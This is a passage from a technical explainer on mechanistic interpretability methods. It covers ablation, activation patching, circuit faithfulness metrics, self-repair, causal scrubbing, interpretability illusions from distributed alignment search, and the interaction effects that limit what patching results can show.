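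Replacing a component's output with the best constant doesn't remove all its information, though. For these sentences, the constant may well encode that the next word is a name, because this is true of all of them. A component that supplies only that fact will look unimportant, as it would under mean ablation.

### Activation patching on one pair of prompts

Activation patching is resample ablation with a carefully chosen second text. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the usual procedure:

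1. Run the model on a clean prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", and store its activations. It answers "Paris".
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, "The Colosseum is in". It answers "Rome".
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite the output of one component with the value stored in step 1.
4. Measure how far the answer has moved from "Rome" toward "Paris", and repeat for every component.

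The usual measure is the logit difference LD, the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome", rescaled so that 0 means no change and 1 means a complete return to the clean answer:

$$\text{effect} = \frac{\text{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\text{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

Suppose the difference is 4 on the clean prompt, −4 on the corrupted one and 2 after patching. The effect is then 6/8, or 0.75.

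Patching finds only components that respond differently to the two prompts. A head whose output indicates that the answer is a city has about the same output for both landmarks, so swapping that output has little effect. The researcher's choice of prompts therefore determines which components patching can find. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest pairing "The Colosseum is in" with an Italian translation to find where the model represents the language of the prompt, or replacing "city" with "country" in a longer version of the prompt to find what determines the kind of answer.

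One can also patch in the other direction, copying corrupted activations into the clean run. This tests whether a component is necessary for the answer, while the procedure above tests whether it is sufficient to restore it. The two tests can give different results. If the model needs both A and B, restoring A alone doesn't recover the answer because B is still corrupted, but corrupting A alone breaks it. If either A or B is enough, restoring one recovers the answer, but corrupting one has no effect. An experiment in only one direction can therefore miss parts of the mechanism.

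Zhang and Nanda also compared corrupting a prompt by swapping its key words with corrupting it by adding random noise. In a test of factual recall with GPT-2 XL, a larger model, noise made the peak in the middle layers two to five times as high as swapping did. On the Mary-and-John task, noise made a head that detects repeated names look harmful, although other evidence suggests that it helps. Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping words, which leaves the prompt as ordinary text.

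### The indirect-object circuit

Wang and colleagues used these tools to build one of the most detailed explanations of a language model's behaviour at the time, a circuit of 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small. Its main parts work roughly like this:

1. At the second "John", "duplicate token" heads attend to the first "John" and record that the name has already occurred, and where.
2. At the end of the sentence, "S-inhibition" heads pick up this signal and steer later heads away from "John".
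3. "Name mover" heads attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

The other heads include two that make the correct answer less likely. Wang and colleagues used path patching to find out which heads feed into which. This technique changes a head's output only in the input to particular later components.

They then tested whether the circuit could do the task alone, by mean-ablating every attention head outside it and leaving the feed-forward blocks intact. They took the averages over sentences with the same templates but three different names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". These averages preserve information about the grammar and the presence of names, but not about which name occurs twice in the original sentence. Averages over the original sentences would also have preserved the information that one name occurs twice.

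Let $F$ be the average logit difference between the correct name and the other one, $M$ the full model and $C$ the circuit. The logit difference recovered is

$$\frac{F(C)}{F(M)} \times 100\%$$

The full model scored 3.56 and the circuit came within 0.46 of that, so the circuit recovered 87 percent of the full model's score. Wang and colleagues call this criterion faithfulness, but it compares only outputs, so it is narrower than what Jacovi and Goldberg mean by the term.

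In the same paper, a simpler circuit that omitted the two opposing heads and some backup heads came within 0.1 of the full model. It was "more faithful" than the complete circuit because it left out parts that the model uses, so meeting this criterion does not show that a circuit is complete.

Wang and colleagues therefore added two criteria. Completeness requires the circuit and the model to respond alike to further damage. For every subset $K$ of the circuit, the gap

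$$\bigl|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)\bigr|$$

should be small. Suppose the model contains two identical mechanisms, either of which is enough, and the circuit includes only one. The circuit is perfectly faithful, but after the removal of that mechanism the circuit fails and the model carries on.

Minimality requires every head $v$ in the circuit to matter in at least some situation. There has to be a subset $K$ for which removing $v$ as well makes a clear difference:

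$$\bigl|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)\bigr|$$

Each of the 26 heads changed the score by at least 1 percent of its original value, which is a low threshold. In the completeness test, Wang and colleagues found small gaps when they removed random subsets or whole classes of heads. When they searched for the worst subset, they found a gap of 3.09, nearly as large as the full model's score. They reported this as a failure and could not say what the heads in the subsets they found this way had in common.

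### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness for heads

These criteria resemble the ERASER scores for words. Faithfulness corresponds to sufficiency, since both are measured by keeping only the explanation and comparing the result with the original. Comprehensiveness corresponds to removing the circuit from the model and measuring how much of the behaviour disappears.

Completeness includes both. If $K$ is empty, the gap is $|F(C) - F(M)|$, which is faithfulness. If $K$ is the whole circuit, the gap is between the model without the circuit and a model in which every head has been replaced, so it is small only if the remaining heads cannot do the task. Completeness also covers every subset in between, but a circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, which is too many to check.

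ERASER's criteria only roughly match those for circuits. ERASER rewards a rationale that makes the model more confident than the full text does, but a circuit that outperforms the full model is as wrong as one that falls short by the same amount. ERASER also compares rationales of the same size instead of requiring them to be minimal. Most importantly, deleting a word leaves the other words unchanged, whereas ablating a head can change the output of later heads.

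### Self-repair

When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name mover heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5 percent. Other heads, which they named backup name movers, had started to copy the name instead. They suspected that these backups came from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so encourages redundancy.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same behaviour in a model with 7 billion parameters that Google DeepMind had trained without dropout. They measured each layer's direct and total effects on the logit of the answer. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to that logit. The total effect is how much the logit changes after ablating the layer and letting all later layers recompute their outputs. The total effect was often smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it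 to be at least as large, because an ablation can also disrupt later layers. Over 1,209 factual prompts, changes in later layers made up for about 70 percent of the drop in the logit when the ablated layer was in the middle of the network.

Some of this compensation is replacement, in which a later attention layer contributes more than before. Ablating a component can also remove a later component's opposing response to it. If a head adds 1 to the logit of the answer and a later feed-forward block responds by subtracting 0.7, ablating the head removes both contributions, so the logit falls by only 0.3 even though no other component has replaced the head.

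In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) studied single heads on ordinary text rather than factual prompts. They define self-repair as the change in the logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If ablation removes a head's direct contribution of 0.5 but the logit falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. They found self-repair in several families of models, but it varied widely from one token to the next, and sometimes the answer became more likely after the ablation.

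Part of the model's compensation for a removed head comes from normalization. Before computing logits, the model divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head's output usually makes the stream smaller, so everything else ends up larger after the division, including other evidence for the same answer. This could make up for about 30 percent of a head's direct effect, although Rushing and Nanda treat this figure as rough.

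A small effect after an ablation is therefore weak evidence that a component is unimportant, because other components may have compensated for its loss. Deleting one of two redundant image patches likewise reveals little about either. Rushing and Nanda find it unclear what the "true effect" of a fully compensated head would be. That depends on whether we are asking if the head produces the answer in the intact model, which it does, or if the model needs the head to produce the answer, which it doesn't.

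The problem may be less serious for finding circuits. A few heads usually matter far more than the rest, so they stand out even after losing 70 percent of their apparent effect. Borderline heads are easier to misjudge, especially if only some have backups. Measuring direct effects alongside ablations, or ablating suspected backups together, helps catch such cases.

### Causal scrubbing

The 87 percent score depends only on which heads are in the circuit. It would be exactly the same if the "name movers" did something quite different from moving names. Redwood Research designed causal scrubbing to test what each part is supposed to represent as well. It requires a hypothesis in the form of a diagram that states which activations matter and which feature of the input each one stands for. The test then replaces activations in every way that should be harmless if the hypothesis is true:

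- An activation that supposedly represents a feature gets its value from a random other input on which that feature is the same.
- An activation that is supposedly irrelevant gets its value from any random input.

Suppose a model reads three numbers and should report whether either of the first two is greater than 3. The hypothesis is that activation A represents whether the first number is greater than 3, B does the same for the second, and the third number is irrelevant. When the model processes (5, 6, 7), the test may replace A with its value on (8, 0, 4), since 5 and 8 are both greater than 3, but it may not replace B with its value on that input, because 6 is greater than 3 and 0 is not. The procedure works backward from the output to the input, makes all the replacements in the same run, and then compares the model's performance with the original.

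A more specific hypothesis permits more replacements, so it is less likely to pass. Redwood Research applied this test to a small transformer that checks whether parentheses are balanced. Two partial explanations preserved 88 and 84 percent of its performance, and combining them preserved 72 percent. Another test examined induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it. The standard account of these heads preserved only 35 percent of a two-layer model's performance. Extending the account in several ways, such as by allowing the heads to match three tokens instead of one, raised the figure to 86 percent.

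Passing causal scrubbing does not prove a hypothesis. If two features always occur together in the data, the test cannot show which of them an activation represents. A hypothesis can also score too well by leaving out heads that work against the correct answer, as the simpler indirect-object circuit did.

Few researchers adopted causal scrubbing. In a later review, one of its developers blamed the effort of implementing it and its tendency to make explanations look bad, which the developer thought they deserved. The developer also called the results for the indirect-object circuit mediocre and said that causal scrubbing had helped convince the group to give up interpretability research. Someone pointed out in reply that explanations of very small models trained on modular arithmetic had done quite well on the test. So the low scores probably aren't just the result of an impossible standard,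 although nobody knows what score a good explanation of a large model would get.

### One circuit, many scores

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, asked how much a faithfulness score depends on the circuit and how much on the way people measure it. They identify six choices that define an ablation:

1. the size of the units, such as layers, heads or neurons;
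2. whether to ablate a unit's whole output (a node), its output as one later unit receives it (an edge), or an entire path from input to output;
3. the replacement value;
4. whether to ablate at every token position or only at some;
5. whether to damage a clean run or repair a corrupted one;
6. whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it.

They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same choices.

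| Task studied | Units | Ablated part | Value | Positions | Procedure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gender bias | Heads, neurons | Node | Resample | All | Repair the circuit |
| Factual recall | Layers | Node | Resample | Some | Repair the circuit |
| Indirect object | Heads | Node | Mean | Some | Damage the rest |
| Automated circuit search | Heads, blocks | Edge | Resample | All | Damage the rest |
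| Python documentation | Heads | Node | Resample | All | Repair the circuit |
| Later year ("greater than") | Heads, blocks | Path | Resample | All | Damage the rest |
| Sports players | Heads, blocks | Path | Resample | Some | Damage the rest |

The table gives the choices for evaluating a circuit. Two of the studies had used different ones to find it.

Miller and colleagues then kept the indirect-object circuit fixed and varied the ablation method. Ablating edges instead of nodes raised the score substantially. Resampling gave lower scores than mean ablation, and ablating at every position gave lower scores than ablating only at the positions outside the circuit. Depending on the combination, the score of 87 percent could rise above 100 percent or fall below 0. Wang and colleagues had described their circuit in terms of edges and positions, so ablating edges at specific positions fits their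 hypothesis best. The median score with this method was well over 100 percent, which means the circuit favoured the correct name more strongly than the full model did.

Smaller details also affected the score. It rose with the number of reference sentences used for the averages, and it was higher for sentences that mention the two names in one order than in the other. It also depended on whether the circuit's average logit difference was divided by the model's, or the ratio was computed for each prompt and then averaged. If the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2, the first method gives 2.5/2.5, or 100 percent. The second averages 75 and 200 percent, which gives 137.5 percent.

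Scores for single prompts varied even more, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent. Miller and colleagues take this variation as a sign that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) argues instead that extremely poor scores on single prompts often come from the definition of the score rather than a defect in the circuit. The most extreme values support this view. If the model barely prefers one name, with a logit difference of 0.01, a circuit with a difference of 1 scores 10,000 percent. But the definition does not explain the wide spread among typical prompts as easily.

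The circuit for sports players, which recalls whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball, shows how the choice of replacement value can determine the result. Replacing the whole computation with averages reduces the model's accuracy to chance, about a third. With resampling, the replacement always comes from a prompt about a player of a different sport, and the circuit's accuracy is 0 percent. The researchers who proposed this circuit wanted to locate where recall happens rather than find every part involved, so the low score doesn't refute them.

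### Does the ablation define the task?

Miller and colleagues found the clearest case in a tiny transformer whose weights come from a program instead of training, so its mechanism is known. At each position, it outputs the proportion of characters so far that are an "x". One edge carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every input. Resampling therefore preserves this information and the circuit doesn't need the edge, but zero ablation destroys it, so the circuit has to include the edge. An earlier study had treated the zero-ablation circuit as the correct answer when testing search algorithms that rely on resampling, so the algorithms seemed to make mistakes. When the resampling circuit was used instead, and all three algorithms scored edges, they recovered it perfectly.

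They conclude that the prompts and the ablation together define the task a circuit has to do. If the heads outside the indirect-object circuit output zeros, the circuit has to determine both that a name comes next and which name it is. If those heads output averages over similar sentences, the averages already carry the information that a name comes next, so the circuit only has to determine which one.

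For the replacement value, this seems more of a clarification than a flaw. Zero and mean ablation measure different, well-defined properties of the same model. Hase and colleagues made a similar point about deleted words. A claim about a circuit is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the ablation used, and two circuits found with different ablations may both be correct.

The same defence doesn't work for choices that aren't part of anyone's idea of the task, such as the number of reference sentences or whether to average before dividing. When a score depends on those, the measurement is unreliable. With so many choices, researchers can also easily settle on a combination that makes the circuit look better than it is, even without meaning to. They could guard against this by fixing the choices before they see any scores, or by reporting results for several combinations.

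Li and Janson searched by computer for circuits that do better than handmade ones. Under the older ablations, they found indirect-object circuits with fewer edges than the handmade one and 84 to 85 percent less loss. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had only 29 percent less loss. They count this smaller gap in favour of optimal ablation, because the people who built the handmade circuit had studied the model in detail. But this assumes that the handmade circuit is nearly right, which the score was supposed to test.

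### Stability on new data

Later studies tested whether the same procedure finds the same circuit twice. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) repeatedly resampled a set of prompts and searched for a circuit each time. It measured agreement with the Jaccard index, the number of edges that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The average was 0.561. Two circuits of equal size with that score share about 72 percent of their edges. Agreement was lower in larger models.

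Some of this instability is sampling error, and *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* introduces a search method that reduces it. Redundancy presumably contributes too, because if a circuit needs only one of two interchangeable heads, the search may pick either.

Published circuits also contain unnecessary parts. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* statistically tested whether six of them preserve the model's behaviour, whether the behaviour is confined to the circuit, and whether every edge is needed. The circuit for Python documentation passed the last of these tests. Removing a fifth of the edges from each of two circuits had little effect on how well they approximated the model.

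According to *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, rewording the prompts changes the circuit because the model uses different components for different templates. More data will not fix this problem. Wang and colleagues built their sentences from 15 templates, all with two names in an opening clause and a gift or purchase in the main clause. If the 2026 result applies to their task, the 26 heads explain how GPT-2 small completes sentences of that form, but the model may use other heads when asked in another way who received the drink.

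## What a successful activation patch shows

Suppose a researcher patches an activation from the Eiffel Tower prompt into the Colosseum prompt, and the model answers "Paris". This looks like direct evidence of where the model recalls the city. The reasoning usually goes something like this:

1. The patch produced the answer that belongs to the other prompt.
2. The patched model was in a state that it could also reach on ordinary text.
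3. The patched activation would have about the same effect if other parts of the model were in a different state.
4. The model therefore uses this activation to recall the city, and the measured effect describes its role.

Only step 1 is an observation. Steps 2 and 3 are assumptions, and the patch itself tests neither of them.

### A direction that works without being used

The output of an attention head or feed-forward block contains many kinds of information. Researchers who want to isolate one kind often patch a single direction in activation space and leave the rest alone. With $v$ for a direction of length one, $h_s$ for the activation on the source prompt and $h_t$ for the activation on the target prompt, the patched activation is

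$$h_{\text{patched}} = h_t + \bigl(v^\top h_s - v^\top h_t\bigr)\,v$$

Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses gradient descent to find a direction $v$ that produces the expected answer when patched. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that patching such a direction can produce that answer even if the model doesn't use it.

Their smallest example is a network that copies a number $x$ to its output through three hidden units:

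$$h = (x,\; 0,\; x), \qquad y = 0\cdot h_1 + 2\cdot h_2 + 1\cdot h_3 = x$$

The output does not depend on $h_1$, so this unit is "causally disconnected". The unit $h_2$ is "dormant", because it would affect the output if it changed, but it is always zero. Only $h_3$ does the copying.

We now patch from the input 5 into the input 1 along the diagonal between the first two axes, $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$. The two activations are (5, 0, 5) and (1, 0, 1). The patch adds 2 to each of the first two units, which gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is $2\cdot 2 + 1 = 5$. We would expect this result from patching the unit that stores $x$, yet $h_3$ still has its old value of 1. The output changed because the patch moved $h_2$, which is normally 0, by an amount that depended on the difference in $h_1$, which has no effect on the output. No input to this network produces the state (3, 2, 1).

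Each feed-forward block in GPT-2 small computes 3,072 numbers internally and then compresses them to 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its internal activation cannot affect its output.

Makelov and colleagues looked for the effect in GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit. They used DAS at two places in layer 8, between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers, to find a direction for the order of the names. The table gives the average fall in the logit difference between the right and wrong names. A fall of more than 100 percent means the model prefers the wrong name on average, which is the aim of the patch.

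| What the patch replaces | Feed-forward block | Residual stream |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The direction that DAS found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the feed-forward block, most of the effect depended on dimensions that cannot affect the block's output on their own. Replacing the block's whole activation slightly raised the model's confidence in the right name. The direction in the residual stream passed both checks, but "disconnected" there means only that the three name mover heads do not use that part to direct their attention.

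They expect such directions in any feed-forward block between two components that communicate through the residual stream. The block receives the information, so some direction inside it will vary with that information, and another can change what later components receive. They even found a working direction after replacing the block's weights with random ones.

Patching along similar directions changed single facts in GPT-2 XL. Makelov and colleagues showed that these patches are nearly equivalent to a popular method of editing a fact by slightly changing a block's weights. This helps explain why such edits work even in layers that do not seem to store the fact.

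### The dispute over the word "illusion"

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu, Geiger and colleagues, some of whom helped develop DAS, agree that the geometry is common. But they see it as a fact about how networks represent information and object to calling it an illusion.

They argue in part that the check for disconnected parts also rejects good directions. In the three-unit network, the direction (0, 0, 1) is clearly the right one, but part of it, (0, −0.4, 0.8), has no effect on the output. Patching 5 into 1 along the rest of it, (0, 0.4, 0.2), gives 1.8 instead of 5, so only 20 percent of the effect is left.

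That figure depends on leaving the remaining vector at its shortened length. The patching formula requires a vector of length one, and rescaling to that length returns the output to 5, although Wu and colleagues expected rescaling to make the loss worse. But the misleading diagonal direction also gives 5 once its disconnected part is removed and the rest is rescaled. In a network with a single output, only one direction affects that output, so every direction put through this check ends up the same. The small network therefore illustrates the problem well but cannot show whether the check works.

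The critics' objections to the experiments are stronger. The patch in the feed-forward block flipped only 4.2 percent of the answers. They read this as a failure to find any structure, since DAS often reaches much higher figures elsewhere. They add that the logit difference can halve without changing any answer, for example when a probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. That example is more extreme than the experiment because it starts near even odds, while the logit difference in the experiment averaged about 3.5, or odds of 33 to 1. Several components usually share a signal in this task, so a component would matter if patching it removed nearly half of that margin.

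The factual experiment is easier to fault, because Makelov and colleagues trained and tested each direction on a single pair of facts. With only one pair, a search can find a direction that just makes the model output the other answer. The name-order result doesn't have this weakness, because they tested that direction on new names and sentence templates.

Much of the dispute is about what the patch is supposed to establish. It does establish that moving along this direction changes the answer. But the −8 percent result for the whole feed-forward block is good evidence against the claim that the block normally passes on the order of the names, and that result doesn't depend on splitting the direction into parts. The block may still contain two real signals that cancel almost exactly, with the patch disturbing only one of them. Makelov and colleagues say they cannot rule this out but consider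 it unlikely to be common.

### Patched activations often leave the normal range

The state (3, 2, 1) is off-distribution, and such states are common. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, explain why with a simple case. Suppose a model's normal activations fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. Patching the second coordinate of (0, 1) into the point (1, 0) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc because it is 1.41 from the origin. They prove that for any convex region of normal activations, except a box with sides parallel to the axes, some patch of this kind produces a point outside the region.

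They also measured three common interventions on Llama-based models: adding the average difference between two conditions, replacing an activation with its sparse autoencoder reconstruction, and DAS. In each case, the altered activations differed from normal ones more than two samples of normal activations differed from each other.

This is often harmless. If the next layer multiplies the activation $h$ by a matrix $W$, and the patch adds a vector $d$ with $Wd = 0$, then $W(h + d) = Wh$, so the rest of the model receives the same input however long $d$ is. A later layer may also depend only on whether a number is positive, so that an unusual positive value has the same effect as a normal one.

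Grant and colleagues illustrate the harmful case with three units whose outputs add up to a score, where a positive score means class A. Normal inputs from class A produce (0.25, 0, 0) or (0, 0.5, 0), and inputs from class B produce zeros. Adding the average difference between the classes to one class B activation in the previous layer produces (0, 0, 0.5). The network then outputs A, as the experimenter predicted, but through a unit that no normal input activates. In an extended version of the network, the same patch produces the expected answer in some contexts and an unrelated one in others, so a small set of test prompts could miss the problem.

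Whether a departure from normal activations matters depends on the claim. Someone explaining how the network normally recognizes A should care which unit produced the answer, but someone who only wants to steer the network toward A need not. Grant and colleagues had no general method for telling harmful departures from harmless ones. They reduced the distance from normal activations by adding a penalty to the search for a direction, and small penalties did not make the patches less successful. They warn that this lowers the risk but does not eliminate it.

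### Planting pathways in real models

Researchers usually can't check whether a patch succeeded for the right reason, because they don't know the model's mechanism. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, solved this problem by adding known pathways to four pretrained models: GPT-2 small (124 million parameters), Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. They ran 1,405,500 interventions in 928 configurations. The two tasks were to choose "is" or "are" after phrases like "The keys near the cabinet", and "he" or "she" after phrases like "The king from Paris said that".

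A planted unit takes the input $\tilde{x}$ of a later feed-forward block and computes

$$a(x) = \text{ReLU}\bigl(u^\top \tilde{x} - b\bigr)$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and $u$ is a chosen direction. Liu and Chen set the threshold $b$ slightly above the highest value of $u^\top \tilde{x}$ on any of their prompts. The unit is therefore silent on all of them, and the model's answers stay the same. If a patch pushes the model past the threshold, the unit switches on and can change the answer. To find out whether a successful patch depended on the planted units, Liu and Chen switched them off and repeated it. If the answer flipped, they counted a wrong-mechanism success.

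They planted the pathways in four ways. Some used new units, some drove one existing neuron, and some spread the same signal over 64 neurons. The hardest to detect spread it over 128 neurons and kept each neuron's value within its normal range, so only the combination of values was unusual.

Liu and Chen then compared ways of telling wrong-mechanism successes from genuine ones. They scored each test by the probability that it rates a random wrong-mechanism success as more suspicious than a random genuine one, so 0.5 is chance. An obvious test measures how far the patched activation lies from normal activations. On the pronoun task, two such measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46 across all models and types of pathway, which means that patched activations were usually closer to normal in wrong-mechanism successes than in genuine ones.

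Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway lets a small, ordinary-looking change alter the decision, while a genuine success often needs a larger one. Their design may partly explain the size of this effect, because they made the pathways sensitive enough that a modest overshoot moved the logit difference by about 3. Distance was more useful when they included unsuccessful patches, scoring between 0.53 and 0.84 at finding interventions in which a planted pathway supplied most of the decision margin. But researchers draw their conclusions from successful patches, where distance was least useful.

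Their own test looks at what happens after the patch. It records the normal range of every later feed-forward neuron at the final token, using only ordinary runs that end in the same answer. It then repeats the patched run while holding each neuron within that range. If $\text{LD}$ is the logit difference after the patch and $\text{LD}_{\text{clamped}}$ is the difference with the neurons held in range, the score is

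$$\frac{\max\bigl(0,\ \text{sign}(\text{LD})\,(\text{LD} - \text{LD}_{\text{clamped}})\bigr)}{\text{median}\,|\text{LD}| \text{ on ordinary prompts}}$$

For example, suppose the typical difference is 4 and clamping lowers the patched difference from 3 to −1. The score is then 4/4, or 1, which means that abnormal activity had added as much to the patched difference as the size of a typical difference. A change that has no effect on later layers scores zero, however far it moves the activation.

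| Test | Pathways that push single neurons out of range | Pathways that keep every neuron in range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Distance to the nearest normal activation | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Clamping later neurons | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| Moving later activations to nearby normal combinations, then clamping | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

The high scores in the middle column are less impressive than they look, because clamping nearly undoes what Liu and Chen planted. They treat those cases as a sanity check. The right-hand column is more informative, and its results depend heavily on the model and task. Moving each later layer's activation toward combinations seen in normal runs raised the score on in-range pathways to between 0.73 and 0.85 for both Pythia models and for verb agreement in Qwen2.5-7B. On pronouns it reached only 0.57 for GPT-2 and 0.48 for Qwen2.5-7B, so this case remains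 unsolved.

### Searches find the shortcuts

DAS makes the problem worse because it searches for any direction that changes the answer. When Liu and Chen trained it on models with planted pathways of the easily visible kinds, 81 to 100 percent of its successes on pronouns came mainly through those pathways. On verb agreement, the figure was at most 7 percent in GPT-2, where the model's own signal is strong, but 47 to 76 percent in Qwen2.5-7B.

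Researchers also kept distributed alignment search (DAS) from using the directions that contain most of the genuine signal. DAS still succeeded on 8 to 26 percent of the pronoun examples, mostly through planted pathways. A high success rate for a learned direction is therefore weak evidence of a natural mechanism if an easier route is available.

In GPT-2, nearly all pronoun successes came mainly from planted pathways when the search had no penalty on unusual activity in later layers. Adding the penalty cut that share to under 5 percent, while the overall success rate fell only from 94–98 percent to 87–89 percent. The penalty didn't solve this problem when the search had no access to the genuine signal, as at least 92 percent of the remaining successes still came mainly from planted pathways.

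Planted pathways show what a search does when a shortcut exists, but not how often real models contain one. Liu and Chen therefore applied the clamping test to unmodified models and counted the successes in which abnormal activity supplied more than a typical margin. For ordinary patches and unrestricted DAS in GPT-2 and Pythia, at most 0.8 percent of successes met this threshold. Restricted searches that excluded a single main direction of variation in Pythia-6.9B produced 2,232 successes, none of which met the threshold. Those successes probably came from genuine information spread over more directions than the search had excluded.

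Qwen2.5-7B was the exception when the search excluded one or four main directions. About 30 percent of its successes on verb agreement then depended on abnormal activity (49 of 154 and 47 of 155), as did 10 of 71 and 8 of 69 on pronouns. Ordinary patches and unrestricted DAS produced no such cases in its main results. All of the cases involved patches at the final token, which drove normally active neurons beyond their usual range. Liu and Chen call these cases candidates because there is no planted answer to confirm them and self-repair in later layers can distort the clamping test.

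The low figures elsewhere are reassuring about only one kind of failure, in which a patch succeeds through the wrong mechanism and single neurons leave their range. In models with planted pathways, the same threshold caught 80 to 94 percent of these cases, but at most 2.6 percent of wrong-mechanism successes in which single neurons stayed within their range. The test also covers only feed-forward neurons at the final token, so it would miss a pathway through attention or at an earlier position.

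### Effects that depend on the rest of the model

Even a patch that stays within the normal range measures an effect in only one setting. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) considers two heads, A and B, where B uses A's output. Suppose patching B raises the logit difference by 0.5. Circuit explanations often assume that B would still contribute 0.5 if A changed, but patching one head at a time generally can't test this assumption.

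To see why, summarize each head's output by one number, $a$ and $b$. Patching B leaves $a$ at its original value $a_0$. Patching A lets B recompute, and if B responds linearly, it lands on $b = ma + c$. All the states in the experiment therefore lie on two lines, and the following term is zero on both:

$$g = (a - a_0)(b - ma - c)$$

Suppose components A and B hold the numbers $a$ and $b$, which both start at 0, and B copies A, so $b = a$ unless B is patched. Adding any multiple of $b - a$ to an explanation then doesn't change its fit to the unpatched data. For example, one explanation might say that the logit difference is $b$, and another that it is $b + a(b - a)$. Patching only A to 1 also changes B to 1, so both explanations predict 1. Patching only B to 3 leaves A at 0, so both predict 3. Patching A to 1 and B to 3 together distinguishes them, because the first predicts 3 and the second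 predicts 5.

The problem grows with the number of components. A cubic formula in two variables has 10 coefficients. Measurements along one line fix four numbers, and measurements along the other add only three because the lines cross. This leaves 3 of the 10 dimensions, or 30 percent, undetermined. With five components, the formula has 56 coefficients and the measurements fix 16 dimensions, leaving 71.4 percent undetermined.

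These percentages assume that activations lie exactly on straight lines, but real activations scatter around them. In 185 runs on GPT-2 small, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, Kadu and colleagues found that patching single sites never left a cubic interaction completely undetermined. Still, in 171 of those runs, patching both sites together made the interaction corresponding to $g$ more than ten times as visible, in mean square, as patching single sites did.

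Their direct test adds the two missing measurements. Let $Y(u, v)$ be the logit difference when A's output is $u$ and B's output is $v$, with 0 standing for a head's original output. The change in B's effect is

$$T(u,v) = \bigl[Y(u,v) - Y(u,0)\bigr] - \bigl[Y(0,v) - Y(0,0)\bigr]$$

The first bracket is B's effect after A has changed, and the second is B's effect before that change. With $u = 1$ and $v = 3$, $T$ is 0 for the first invented explanation above and 3 for the second, so the test distinguishes them.

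Kadu and colleagues applied it to the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small, with an S-inhibition head as A and a name mover head as B. In the median run, the name mover's effect changed by 2.62 percent of its typical size (as a root mean square over the tested states). The largest change within a run was typically 17.4 percent. A preregistered repeat on 24 new prompts met both criteria for a small change in all eight sentence templates. A planned comparison with unrelated heads was inconclusive because most of those heads' contrasts were too close to numerical noise.

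This is good evidence that the two heads' outputs combine almost additively. But S-inhibition heads supposedly work by changing which name the name mover copies, and the test can't measure that effect because it holds the name mover's output fixed.

In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) found much larger changes when they let the rest of the model vary. Restoring the main name mover head's output in a corrupted run raised the logit difference by 2.575, but corrupting the same output in a clean run lowered it by only 0.294. The head ranks first in importance among all heads by one measurement and twelfth by the other, although only the rest of the model differs between them.

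They prove that this interaction is limited by how much the head's output changes between the two prompts, how much everything else changes, and how sharply the later computation curves. When the corrupted prompts only swapped the two names, the two ways of patching ranked heads almost identically (correlation 0.919). With three unrelated names, the correlation was 0.509, and in GPT-2 medium it was as low as 0.15. Similar prompts therefore make effects more stable, but they can also hide parts of a mechanism. With swapped names, for example, none of the circuit's four induction heads ranked among the 26 most important.

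Interactions also matter for whole circuits. Ablating all 144 heads in GPT-2 small lowered the logit difference by 3.68, while ablating only the 26 heads in the published circuit lowered it by 4.75. The other 118 heads help the model when the circuit is intact but push it toward the wrong name when the circuit is ablated. No single number describes their contribution, so a report of a patching result should also describe the state of the rest of the model during the measurement.

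### How this differs from masked images

The damage from masking an image shows up as wrong answers, so researchers can detect it by measuring accuracy. That check fails for a patch that activates a dormant pathway, because the patch produces the expected answer. Comparing the patch with a random direction may not help much either, since a random direction will rarely produce the expected answer, and a misleading direction found by distributed alignment search (DAS) would easily beat it.

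The remedies used for image models also carry over poorly. Training an image model on masked images makes it familiar with masks, but training a language model on patched activations could change the mechanism the patch was meant to reveal. The nearest equivalent is to keep patched activations close to normal ones, but Liu and Chen's results show why distance alone is a poor guide to harm. A patch can move an activation far in directions that do not affect later layers, or move it only slightly but turn on a unit that is normally inactive. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to examine how later layers process the patched activation, and even that does not yet reliably detect abnormal combinations of individually normal values.

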